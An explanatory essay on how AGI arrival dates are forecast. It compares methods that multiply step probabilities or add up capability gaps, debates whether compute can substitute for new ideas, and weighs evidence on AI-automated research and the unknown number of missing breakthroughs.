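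Even the middle row is open to dispute. Demski would add training on human feedback, for a total of three, while Scott Alexander's standard would exclude reasoning training. Someone who prefers the first row has to accept that AI went from clumsy translation to writing working software without a breakthrough, in which case AGI might not need one either.

The threshold for what counts as a breakthrough can distort a forecast that takes the number of missing breakthroughs from one source and the rate from another. Suppose two are missing, the upper end of Hassabis's estimate. At one every five years they would take ten years, but at one every 1.4 years they would take less than three. The shorter forecast is a mistake if Hassabis means breakthroughs the size of the transformer, since each would consist of several parts. If the two breakthroughs had seven parts in total, the faster rate would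 also give about ten years. The threshold largely cancels out in the insights model because the same list supplies both the total and the rate, but an expert's remark that one or two breakthroughs are missing comes with no such list.

The size of an idea may also be a poor predictor of its effect. Some people think a minor change to a training procedure, a "missing gear", would greatly improve AI's abilities, even though nobody would call it a breakthrough. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so its importance depended on how much compute people used to compare the two.

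A missing ability can also result from the lack of a more general one. In one online exchange, a commenter proposed that models able to generate realistic three-dimensional scenes over time would supply one of the last few pieces of general intelligence, because people use imagined scenes to remember and plan. Someone replied that this ability in humans grows out of something more general, which a separate scene-generating module would not supply. If that is right, adding the module would shorten the list of remaining breakthroughs without bringing AGI any closer.

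Merging or splitting breakthroughs changes the uncertainty of a forecast even when the average wait stays the same. Suppose that breakthroughs arrive at random and the average wait for AGI is ten years. If AGI depends on one breakthrough, it has an 18% chance of arriving within two years and a 14% chance of taking more than twenty. If it depends on four smaller breakthroughs that arrive in sequence, each with an average wait of two and a half years, those chances fall to about 1% and 4%.

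*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) finds the same pattern in a mathematical model where each new idea speeds up the search for the next. In one illustration, smooth progress would make capability grow without limit after 16.65 months. If the same average growth comes from a few large ideas, the possible arrival times spread out, with a long tail of late ones but also a 14 to 20% chance of reaching that point within a year. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a forecaster who expects one big breakthrough should allow for a wider range of dates, both earlier and later, than one who expects a hundred small ones.

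## Combining the steps that remain

To get a date from a list of missing ideas or abilities, a forecaster has to combine the items on it. One way is to estimate the chance that each item will be achieved by a certain year and multiply the chances, which has produced one of the most sceptical forecasts of AGI. Another is to estimate how long each item will take and add up the times, which has produced one of the most aggressive forecasts.

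### Ten steps by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, multiplied ten probabilities and got a 0.4% chance of what they call "transformative AGI" by 2043. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest, which defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to require such systems to be working at scale by 2043, at less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work. This standard is much harder to meet than matching a capable human at cognitive tasks, because it includes physical work, a price limit and mass deployment.

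| Step | Chance if the earlier steps succeed | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| Find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Get running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
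| Avoid a delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| Avoid derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

The third step lowers the total most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, and thought there was an 80% chance that AGI would need an amount within four orders of magnitude of that. They thought computers were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains and would improve by at most about two orders of magnitude in 15 years. AGI would therefore have to run on at most about a thousandth of the brain's computation. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of that is about 17%, close to their estimate of 16%.

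Cotra estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is at least five orders of magnitude lower. Moving the centre of the same curve down by five orders of magnitude raises the probability of cheap operation to about 74%, but the product of the probabilities for all ten steps is still only 1.8%.

The higher figure is hard to reconcile with what AI systems do with far less compute. At 10²⁰ FLOP per second, GPT-3 could produce nearly 300 million fragments of text every second. In Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), Kokotajlo recalls disagreeing strongly with this part of the forecast. He found that the median estimate of the compute needed to run transformative AI was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more than GPT-4 needs.

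### Whether every step is necessary

The probability that ten steps all succeed is the product of their ten probabilities, provided that each is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. But this product equals the probability of AGI only if AGI requires all ten steps. If AGI could arrive without one of them, the product is a lower bound on its probability.

In an online discussion of the paper, a critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by calculating the chance that all five are above average. That gives 1 in 32, when the correct answer is 1 in 2. Similarly, very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive hardware. The critic conceded that the paper allows for this in its third step, but still could not see what the separate chances for algorithms and fast learning were supposed to represent.

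The critic also doubted that AGI has to learn faster than humans. People learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, and developers can run tens of thousands of copies of a system at once. AI could also automate research first, then use that research to solve robotics.

Sanders replied that learning speed matters more the later AGI is invented. If the algorithms arrived in 2038, developers would have only about four years to train systems for nearly every human task. He expected real-world practice to be the bottleneck, as it has been for self-driving cars, because simulations are imperfect and mistakes on the road are expensive. But he was open to a figure above 40%, and he agreed that automating AI research first was a possible route.

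Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defend against the charge of ignoring alternatives by saying they chose generic steps that do not assume any particular algorithm. Their one firm assumption about technology is that AGI will almost certainly run on transistors made in expensive factories. Choosing generic steps is a good answer to someone who expects a different kind of algorithm, but it does not help if a step is unnecessary.

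Alternatives to each step can raise the overall probability considerably, even if each one is unlikely to work. Ten steps with a 58% chance each would give an overall probability of 0.4%, the same as the paper's list. If every step also had an independent alternative with a 30% chance of working, the chance of getting past each step would rise to 71%, and the chance of getting past all ten would rise to 3%.

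The definition of AGI makes a larger difference. An AI system could do virtually any cognitive task without robots, low running costs or a huge expansion of chip production. Leaving out those three steps and keeping the other odds gives a 9% chance. Leaving out fast learning as well gives 23%. These figures are rough, because the remaining odds assume success at the omitted steps and would change without that assumption. Still, much of the paper's pessimism seems to come from the contest's definition of AGI.

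### Steps that succeed or fail together

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten steps a 58% chance without considering how the steps affect one another. The chance that all ten happen depends on how strongly they are correlated.

| Correlation between steps | Chance that all ten happen |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 7% |
| 0.7 | 24% |
| Perfect | 58% |

The middle rows assume that one hidden factor, such as how hard AGI turns out to be, affects every step equally. With a correlation of 0.7, the tenth step has a 96% chance of happening once the other nine have. A forecaster who ignored those nine successes would give it 58%.

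Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warn against this mistake and believe they avoided it. They assume that a world on track for transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today, so they give that step higher odds than they otherwise would. But they also think success at the early steps would make some later ones harder, so correlation can lower the total as well as raise it. Governments would have more reason to regulate AI, and a country that was falling behind would have more reason to start a war.

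Their reasoning is right in principle, but it is hard to tell whether they adjusted the numbers enough. The 60% for robots, for example, applies to a world where AGI already learns faster than people and costs less to employ. That estimate seems low if such systems arrive early, since they could do much of the engineering themselves, but more reasonable if they arrive only a few years before 2043.

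The conditional probability of each step also has to reflect how much time is left after the earlier ones. Suppose four steps must happen in order, and each takes five years on average once it starts, with a constant chance of finishing at any moment. If all four could start immediately, each would have a 98% chance of finishing within 20 years, and multiplying those chances gives 93%. But each step has to wait for the one before it, so the chance of finishing all four within 20 years is actually 57%. A forecaster who adds up the time each step takes avoids this mistake.

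### Adding up gaps

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a group that includes Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the scenario's first major milestone, a "superhuman coder", would arrive. A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The company should be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies for each of its engineers, with each copy working 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Such a system would not necessarily be AGI, but it could speed up AI research.

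Lifland and Jurkovic's preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts with RE-Bench, a set of realistic AI research tasks that METR created. They counted the benchmark as saturated once an AI system scored 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve in eight hours on each task. They then listed the ways such a system would still fall short of a superhuman coder, and estimated how many months it would take to close each gap at 2024's pace of progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

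| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Managing several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specializing in the company's own work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Gaps not on the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
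| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so a system has to cross the gaps in order. If developers could close all the gaps in parallel, the total time would equal the longest gap, which is 18 months by Lifland's estimates.

Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast comes from a simulation that drew a time for each gap and added the times, not from the sums in the last row. They ran the simulation because a gap's distribution can be lopsided. Lifland gives the feedback gap a median of 6 months but an 80% range of 0.8 to 45, which makes the average about 21 months. They gave the gaps a correlation of 0.7, reasoning that if one is hard to close, the others probably are too. Correlation like this can change the answer fiftyfold when estimates are multiplied, but when they are added it only makes very short and very long totals more likely and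 leaves the average total the same.

The simulation then shortened the total to allow for AI systems that speed up research along the way. Lifland's median was December 2028, with a 10% chance of a date after 2050. FutureSearch endorsed the method in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* but got a median of January 2032 from the model and November 2033 after considering other factors.

All these model dates assume no war, pandemic, government slowdown or major supply disruption. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 38% chance of avoiding all the derailments on their list by 2043. The two forecasts disagree less than they appear to, because the model dates leave out risks that reduce Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's probability by more than half.

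### The critique and the later model

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast. One complaint was that the forecast made almost no use of RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, which put saturation in 2026, but the shape of the curve depended on a maximum score they had guessed. Instead of the curve, the simulation used a range of saturation dates that each forecaster had entered by hand. The gaps were also guesses about a technology that did not exist yet, so they were almost impossible to check.

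titotal objected more strongly to the curve for task length, which Lifland and Jurkovic used in both this method and a simpler one based only on METR's time horizons. In about 40 to 45% of simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Starting from 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

On this curve, AI systems would be able to complete tasks of unlimited length in less than four years, whether they started with tasks that take 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. titotal saw little justification for the curve and showed that other curves fitted the same data but gave dates ranging from within a year to never.

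Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that anyone who lowers the starting length should also lengthen the first doubling time, since the later doublings are easier only because the systems are more capable by then. They also argued that an AI system better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition, so growth must speed up at some point if such a system is possible. This argument supports eventual acceleration, but it doesn't justify choosing 10% or expecting the acceleration to begin now. They agreed that their original argument was underdeveloped and that many curves fit the data.

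The critique also led the team to a bug. The simulation assumed that AI was already speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.1, and that superhuman coders would speed it up by a factor of 8.5. Halfway between these two points, it used a speed-up of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. When run backwards to 2022, it gave a speed-up below 1, as if AI tools had been slowing research down. Fixing the bug moved the median about nine months later. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few of the team's own, moved Lifland's median in the simpler version from August 2027 to November 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo still defend publishing the model because they think intuition combined with a flawed model is better than intuition alone.

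*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes their group's next model, which starts from METR's time horizons instead of RE-Bench. It estimates the task length at which AI could replace a company's whole coding staff, then models how compute, human researchers and automated research affect how soon AI reaches it. With Lifland's median settings, superhuman coders arrive in December 2031, about five years later than in a comparable run of the simpler 2025 version. About two of those years come from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated. Slower growth in compute and staff adds about a year, and so does counting the compute that experiments require. Changes to the estimates, mostly about time horizons, account for the rest.

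The team says that improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did, which is a good reason not to treat the dates from either version as measurements. In August 2026, the team reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving about 70 to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. The scenario was therefore too fast, but by much less than a five-year change in the model might suggest.

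### Gaps that are missing from the list

*Comments on AI 2027* objects that "benchmarks and gaps" has a poor record for forecasting AI. People have weak intuitions about which abilities a task requires, so they discover new gaps after AI systems cross the original ones. A reply pointed out that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from what AGI would need, but accepted that people had once made this mistake about chess.

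Another critic argued that progress on benchmarks overstates how quickly the gaps will close. Developers can improve quickly at anything they can measure, but most abilities on a list of gaps are ones that nobody has found a good way to measure, such as knowing what matters in a messy situation. Lifland and Jurkovic partly allowed for this by estimating how much worse AI systems do without a score to guide them.

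The forecasters also included time for unknown gaps, but Lifland's allowance of 5.5 months is only 13% of his total. If there is a 10% chance that the list omits a problem that would take 20 years to solve, that possibility adds two years to the mean wait but hardly changes the median. A forecaster who reports only a median date can therefore overlook the most serious kind of omitted problem.

Lifland also made allowances outside the list. In the simpler version, he thought a superhuman coder would need to complete real projects that take people six months, but he set the required time horizon on METR's tidier tasks at ten years. His 80% range for that requirement ran from one month to 1,200 years. In April 2025 he moved his overall median to 2030, more than a year later than the benchmarks-and-gaps model's median.

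Both methods are too optimistic about how soon AGI will arrive if they leave out a step, and too pessimistic if they leave out a shortcut. In practice, multiplying tends to be too pessimistic, because people who multiply usually begin by asking what must go right, which makes obstacles easier to think of than ways around them. Adding tends to be too optimistic, because people who add usually begin with a benchmark on which AI systems are improving quickly, and may miss abilities it does not test.

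Splitting steps into smaller ones also affects the methods differently. If a forecaster splits a step with an 80% chance into four and cautiously gives each part 80%, the estimated chance of success falls to 41%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that any product of ten probabilities is almost bound to be low. Splitting a 12-month gap into four 3-month gaps leaves the total at 12 months, so a long list of gaps can look thorough without making the forecast any more cautious.

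## Whether compute or automated research can replace missing ideas

Adding up the remaining orders of magnitude and breakthroughs makes sense only if developers have to close each gap separately, and they may not have to. If enough compute can replace a missing idea, each extra order of magnitude reduces the number of breakthroughs still needed. If it can't, developers who lack an essential idea could keep building larger data centres without getting any closer to AGI.

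Suppose compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year and researchers make one breakthrough every four years. In one case, AGI would take eight more orders of magnitude of compute with today's ideas, and each breakthrough reduces that by two. In the other, AGI takes three more breakthroughs and two more orders of magnitude of compute, and neither can replace the other.

| Case | Years to AGI | If compute grows twice as fast | If breakthroughs come twice as often |
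|---|---|---|---|
| Compute can replace breakthroughs | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Both are essential | 12 | 12 | 6 |

A forecaster who took the eight orders of magnitude from one source and the three breakthroughs from another, then added the two waits, would get 28 years. That counts the same difficulty twice, because the eight orders of magnitude are the extra compute AGI would need without any breakthroughs. Cotra's median of 10³⁵ FLOP is an estimate of this kind, since she asked how much compute AGI-like systems would need with the algorithms of 2020.

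### The bitter lesson

In several parts of AI, methods that use more computation have beaten methods built on human understanding of the problem. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives four examples. In chess, most researchers had tried to build in human knowledge of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did much more computation beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

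Sutton thinks researchers keep making this mistake because the available compute hardly changes over the few years a project lasts, so adding human knowledge is one of the only ways to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, compute becomes much cheaper, and general methods that can use it overtake the specialized ones.

Benson-Tilsen disputes the conclusion that computing power matters in AI and clever algorithms don't, arguing that somebody still has to invent the general methods. Sutton's examples support this view. Compute replaced knowledge about chess openings and vocal tracts, but the winning systems depended on ideas about search and learning, such as having a program play against itself to learn which positions are good. Sutton also recommends building in "meta-methods" that can discover the complexity of the world.

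The bitter lesson is therefore a reason to remove some items from a list of missing breakthroughs and keep others. Learning has tended to make things like a special theory of common sense or physical space unnecessary. But a way to keep learning from experience is a general method, so the lesson is no reason to expect compute to replace it. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel summarizes Sutton's own view: language models can't learn on the job and will need a new architecture to do so, however much developers scale them up.

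Extra compute can sometimes replace even a general method. The 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to early transformers at 2023 scale is about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or four years of compute growth at the rate they assume. Without the transformer, developers might have reached the same accuracy at predicting text around 2027. But the extra compute needed grows with scale. On the same trend, a developer using LSTMs would have to increase compute by at least a third more orders of magnitude than one using transformers to get the same improvement.

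Demski thinks the choice of method has mattered less than the ingenuity and computing power people put into it. In his reading of history, genetic algorithms do about as well as deep learning, and older neural networks about as well as transformers, when they get similar amounts of both. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are some evidence against the claim that older networks match transformers.

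### Birds and aircraft

In the late 1800s, a sceptic of human flight could have pointed out that no engineer knew how birds soar for long distances without flapping or stay steady in the air. Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that this ignorance would have been a poor guide to when people would fly.

Kokotajlo guessed that the important quantity for powered flight was an engine's power-to-weight ratio, and hired a research assistant to collect data on historical engines. The ratio had improved steadily, and powered flight arrived around when engines matched bird muscle. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who flew first but didn't determine the decade in which it happened.

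Kokotajlo describes two ways in which compute could take the place of ideas about intelligence. Developers can use it to search for the ideas, or to make the problem easier so that they need fewer of them. The second way is like giving people engines 100 times as powerful for their weight, which would let them fly in extremely crude machines. He claims that more compute makes it easier to find some design that works, not that any design will work if it is big enough. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with such an engine.

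Even if a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, were enough for AGI, evolution would still have produced small, intricate brains. A brain ten times larger would use far more energy and make birth harder, and a childhood ten times longer would give predators more chances. Kokotajlo therefore considers it almost worthless to list features of the brain that nobody can reproduce. A sceptic has to argue that AGI needs a particular feature, and that developers won't work out how to get it soon after they have enough compute.

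The history of flight also shows the risk of relying on power alone. In late 1903 Samuel Langley tried twice to launch a piloted aircraft from a houseboat on the Potomac. His engine had more than four times the power of the Wright brothers' engine at a similar weight, but his aircraft fell into the river both times. The Wrights, who had spent years learning to control gliders, flew nine days after his second attempt. This fits Kokotajlo's claim about the decade, but a forecaster who compared only their engines would have expected Langley to fly first.

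Kokotajlo calls the comparison weak evidence. It is one case, his engine data are incomplete, and many of the steam-engine figures use the weight of a whole locomotive. The comparison also gives a milestone that is hard to check. An optimist in his essay expects AGI within a few years of developers having enough compute to train a brain-sized network for as long as a human lifetime. Developers passed that milestone in total computation with GPT-4 in 2023, but GPT-4's estimated parameter count was still about 170 times smaller than that of the brain-sized model in Cotra's calculation. Kokotajlo deliberately left open how to measure size and training time, so the optimist can say that developers have not yet reached the milestone.

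Kokotajlo's own example of a feature that might be missing was data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. He sketched an argument that AI systems that learn slowly could not run companies or design new chips, because they would make too many expensive mistakes before gaining enough experience. Larger networks do learn from less data, but on the current trend they might still be far behind people after several more orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but had not checked its claims, and he suspected that somebody in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight was impossible without the energy efficiency of a bird.

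Demski changed his mind about data efficiency because of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a person encounters. Entrants matched GPT-2 by changing the architecture and training on the same text repeatedly. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 is far less capable than leading models. Demski answered that the entrants had small budgets and that a larger effort might reach GPT-4's level. Benson-Tilsen had predicted that in the next few years no language model would match the leading models of the time with 300 times less training data. He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less. If a model did match them with so little data, that would be good evidence that closing the gap in data efficiency does not require a deep new idea.

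### Searching for ideas with spare compute

A developer with three orders of magnitude more compute than one full-sized training run needs could try 1,000 designs. If one in 1,000 of the proposed designs worked, the chance of finding at least one would be 63%, but it would fall to 0.1% if only one in a million worked. Spare compute therefore replaces a missing idea only if the developer already knows roughly which kinds of design might work, or can learn from failed designs how to improve the next ones.

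The developer could shrink each trial a thousandfold and test a million designs. But small trials can miss designs that, like the transformer, show most of their advantage at large scale.

Benson-Tilsen similarly argues that natural selection can favour a genetic change that slightly alters how a brain develops, even if the benefit appears only after 20 years, because selection acts on an animal's whole life. AI developers get most of their feedback from short tasks with clear scores, and from small training runs that they use to plan large ones. This lets them improve some abilities far faster than evolution did, but it gives them little information about the kind of thinking whose benefits take years to appear. He expects the resulting systems to be very strong at whatever the feedback covers and oddly weak elsewhere.

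Simulating something like evolution would restore the missing feedback, but it might also eliminate the savings. Benson-Tilsen adds that evolution took a long sequence of generations, each of which had to live before the next could begin. A larger data centre can simulate more creatures at once, but it doesn't shorten that sequence.

This objection is strongest against a search that starts with very little knowledge. Developers today start with language models trained on most published research, and can ask them to propose the designs. The search then covers a much better set of candidates, though it may also be limited by what people have written down.

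Demski, who is optimistic about the current approach, gave at most a 10% chance that a 568-fold scale-up alone would produce superintelligence by July 2030, which suggests that even optimists may expect little from compute by itself. By the end of his debate with Benson-Tilsen, he saw two routes to runaway progress before 2030. Scaling could produce AI systems capable of major innovation before the money runs out around 2028, or people could find one or two new training methods that lead to runaway progress. At a rate of one such method every two years, they would have time to find only about that many. His final estimate for the two routes combined was about 30%.

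### Research effort when ideas get harder to find

Developers can also spend compute on AI systems that do research. How much this helps depends on how research effort turns into progress, and the record in other fields is discouraging. Bloom and colleagues measured progress as the number of researchers multiplied by the progress each one makes. They found that chip research effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so it had to double about every ten years to keep the pace of progress constant. For the United States economy, they estimated that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

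In a field like chip design, a single doubling of effort would therefore make up for about ten years of ideas getting harder to find. AI systems may not double all of the effort, however. If they speed up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s* and leave the rest alone, the work as a whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

| Share of the work that speeds up | That share goes twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Takes no time at all |
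|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.15 | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.9 | 20 |

Doubling the speed of half the work makes up for only about four years of the decline that Bloom and colleagues found in chip research, and doubling the speed of a quarter makes up for about two. The last column also shows how soon the work that AI can't help with limits the overall speedup.

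Benson-Tilsen and Demski disagree mainly about the size of that share. Benson-Tilsen doubts that automation will more than about double the speed of the research leading to AGI. He argues that having ten times as much free time wouldn't let people produce the necessary ideas ten times as quickly, because the ideas come from deep familiarity and long struggle. He also thinks that leading AI companies are mostly working on something else, and gives their current work less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by 2030.

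Demski believes that huge delays between having ideas and implementing them have held back AI research. A professor might envision a cognitive architecture that takes several generations of graduate students 30 years to build. AI systems that could build it in weeks would let people try every neglected idea and learn from the results. If the professor's original thinking took one year, removing the 30 years of implementation would make the project about 31 times as fast. Demski adds that fields differ, and that a programmer can often make an algorithm ten or a hundred times as fast through steady work, without a brilliant insight. AI researchers can also usually find out quickly whether an idea works.

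### AI systems in AI research by late 2026

Anthropic (2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which is a reason for caution. It reported no sustained doubling in the pace of research.

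The table suggests that nobody should have expected one. Claude led 26% of the work. Even if that work would otherwise have taken 26% of the time and instead took none, research would have gone only about 35% faster. Doubling the speed would require removing half the work. The rise in Claude's share is also too recent to have had much effect on finished models, which take many months to plan and train. The figure does show that the share can grow quickly, and once the speed-up on Claude's part of the work is large, the share matters more than the speed-up.

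In September, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but success on well-defined tasks does not show whether AI can do the part of research that Benson-Tilsen considers decisive.

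Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested that part more directly. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents fail, and people often produce research that other experts would reject. Still, this pattern is what we would expect if AI systems could carry out research before they could judge which results are worth having.

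If the automated share keeps growing, better AI systems could speed up the research that produces still better ones. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how fast the research gets harder. In the chip industry, each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. If AI research were the same, and each doubling in the quality of AI systems sped up research by 20%, every doubling would take about 5% less time than the last. If each doubling sped up research by only 10%, the next would take about 4% longer, compared with 14% longer if research didn't speed up at all.

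Nobody has a good estimate of either number for AI. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and AI systems that generate ideas faster do not speed up the building of data centres, at least at first. In the extreme case from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, where compute limits the gains from better algorithms, the feedback would stop at that limit.

### How long a new paradigm would take

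Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that the wait for AGI could be short even if neither compute nor automated research can replace the missing idea and a new paradigm is needed. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer came out nine years before the essay, so the rule gives a median wait of nine years for an equally important advance. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a median wait of 16 years for an advance of that size.

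If *a* years have passed since the last such advance, the chance of another within *t* years is

*t* / (*a* + *t*).

This is the power law from the discussion of priors, with an exponent of 1 and time in place of resources. It gives a 25% chance of an advance like the transformer within three years, and a 25% chance of one like deep learning within a little over five. Alexander notes that many people who expect language models to reach AGI also think it will take about that long.

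He considers the rule conservative. Ideas may get harder to find, but growing fields add researchers, which he thinks usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant. The AI field has grown unusually fast, and AI systems may soon help with the research. He also expects a new paradigm to spread faster than the last one did. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the data centres.

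The argument works well against the claim that AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. It gives less support to a forecast that AGI is near, because the next paradigm might not be the one AGI needs. If AGI takes two advances as big as the transformer, and the wait for the second starts when the first arrives and follows the same rule, the chance of having both within three years is about 4%, compared with 25% for one. Within nine years it is 18%, compared with 50%.

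Another reason Alexander expects little delay is that he thinks companies have no need to risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. If that improvement stops, he expects them to spend a few months trying existing proposals until one works. The history of the transformer makes this plausible, since a published idea can look ordinary until someone gives it enough compute. But he assumes that one of the existing proposals is sufficient. Benson-Tilsen accepts that a large field will probably find a feasible idea eventually, but he objects to counting it as already found when everyone is leaving it for somebody else to discover.

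## The case that the space of ideas has no known boundary

A forecaster who counts missing ideas has to guess how many ideas AGI needs in total. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen objects that nobody has seen enough of the space of ideas to make that guess. In his 2025 exchange with Demski, he described the space as very big and high-dimensional, so progress along known dimensions reveals little about undiscovered ones.

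### Horses and skyscrapers

Benson-Tilsen imagines someone who notices that the number of horses pulling a carriage has doubled from one to two to four to eight, and concludes that a horse-drawn carriage will soon pull a skyscraper on a trailer. If one horse can pull two tonnes and the skyscraper weighs 300,000 tonnes, the job takes 150,000 horses, or about 14 more doublings. But nobody could harness that many horses to one load. People later built far more powerful vehicles, as the trend suggested, but they had to invent engines and several other technologies that do not appear in a count of horses.

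He treats each new idea as a new dimension of the space. Before people have an idea, they are at or near zero on its dimension, perhaps using part of it without realizing. Moving further along one dimension eventually brings diminishing returns, and he thinks only adding new dimensions can keep returns growing.

Suppose a design has six known features, each with ten possible settings. Researchers have found the right setting for five of them, so they have covered five orders of magnitude and have one left. If a working design also depends on four features that nobody has thought of, again with ten settings each, they have five left and are 50% of the way there instead of 83%. Finding the sixth setting would reduce their count of remaining orders of magnitude to zero, but the design would still fail. The researchers would then know that they had missed something, but not how many features.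 Agreeing on how to measure improbability would not solve this problem, because nobody can count a feature they have never thought of.

Demski broadly agreed with the horse comparison but not with what it implied for AI. He had already said that most apparent exponentials turn out to be S-curves, but that new S-curves have kept coming so far. If they keep coming often enough, a forecaster can extrapolate the power of vehicles without knowing what will replace horses. The comparison is a strong objection to someone who expects one fixed set of ideas to reach AGI, or who measures progress in a unit that belongs to one set of ideas. It is weaker against someone who extrapolates what a whole field achieves, because that forecaster only has to assume that new ideas will arrive about as fast as the old ones run out.

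### How much "deep learning" settles

Benson-Tilsen argues that expecting AGI to use deep learning narrows the search less than some people think. He accepts that every component of the first AGI might use it, but says this would leave almost all the other choices open. He compares it with saying that AGI will be a computer program, which is true, and was real progress for anyone who did not yet understand computation, but still leaves a great many possible programs. He also compares it to people drawing a cordon closer to the mouth of a cave. From outside, they seem to have the cave surrounded, but they have not learned how deep it is.

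Benson-Tilsen makes a similar point about narrower labels in his 2023 essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. People often tell him that AGI needs only one more thing, such as memory, continual learning or self-play. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go through self-play, which gave it an endless supply of games against an opponent that improved as it did. Evolution also relied on a kind of self-play, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that researchers already have the idea that produced human intelligence, because the self-play of evolution and of children contains much more structure than a program playing a copy of itself. A team can therefore cross "self-play" or "memory" off a list of missing breakthroughs without having achieved what the list's author meant.

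Demski answered the point about deep learning by defining the "right paradigm" as a set of concepts, standards and practical skills with which people could build superintelligence, given reasonable time, talent and other resources. By this definition, the general theory of computation is not the right paradigm, but deep learning might be. The definition makes the claim more precise, but it can't show how much is left, because to know that deep learning qualifies, someone would first have to know that its practitioners can find whatever is still missing.

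Kokotajlo also objected that AI developers might succeed without understanding how their systems work inside, just as animal breeders do with their animals. Benson-Tilsen replied that breeders choose among genomes that evolution has already optimized, while AI developers have no comparable stock of working minds to select from. He would expect AGI substantially sooner if developers were modifying emulations of human brains.

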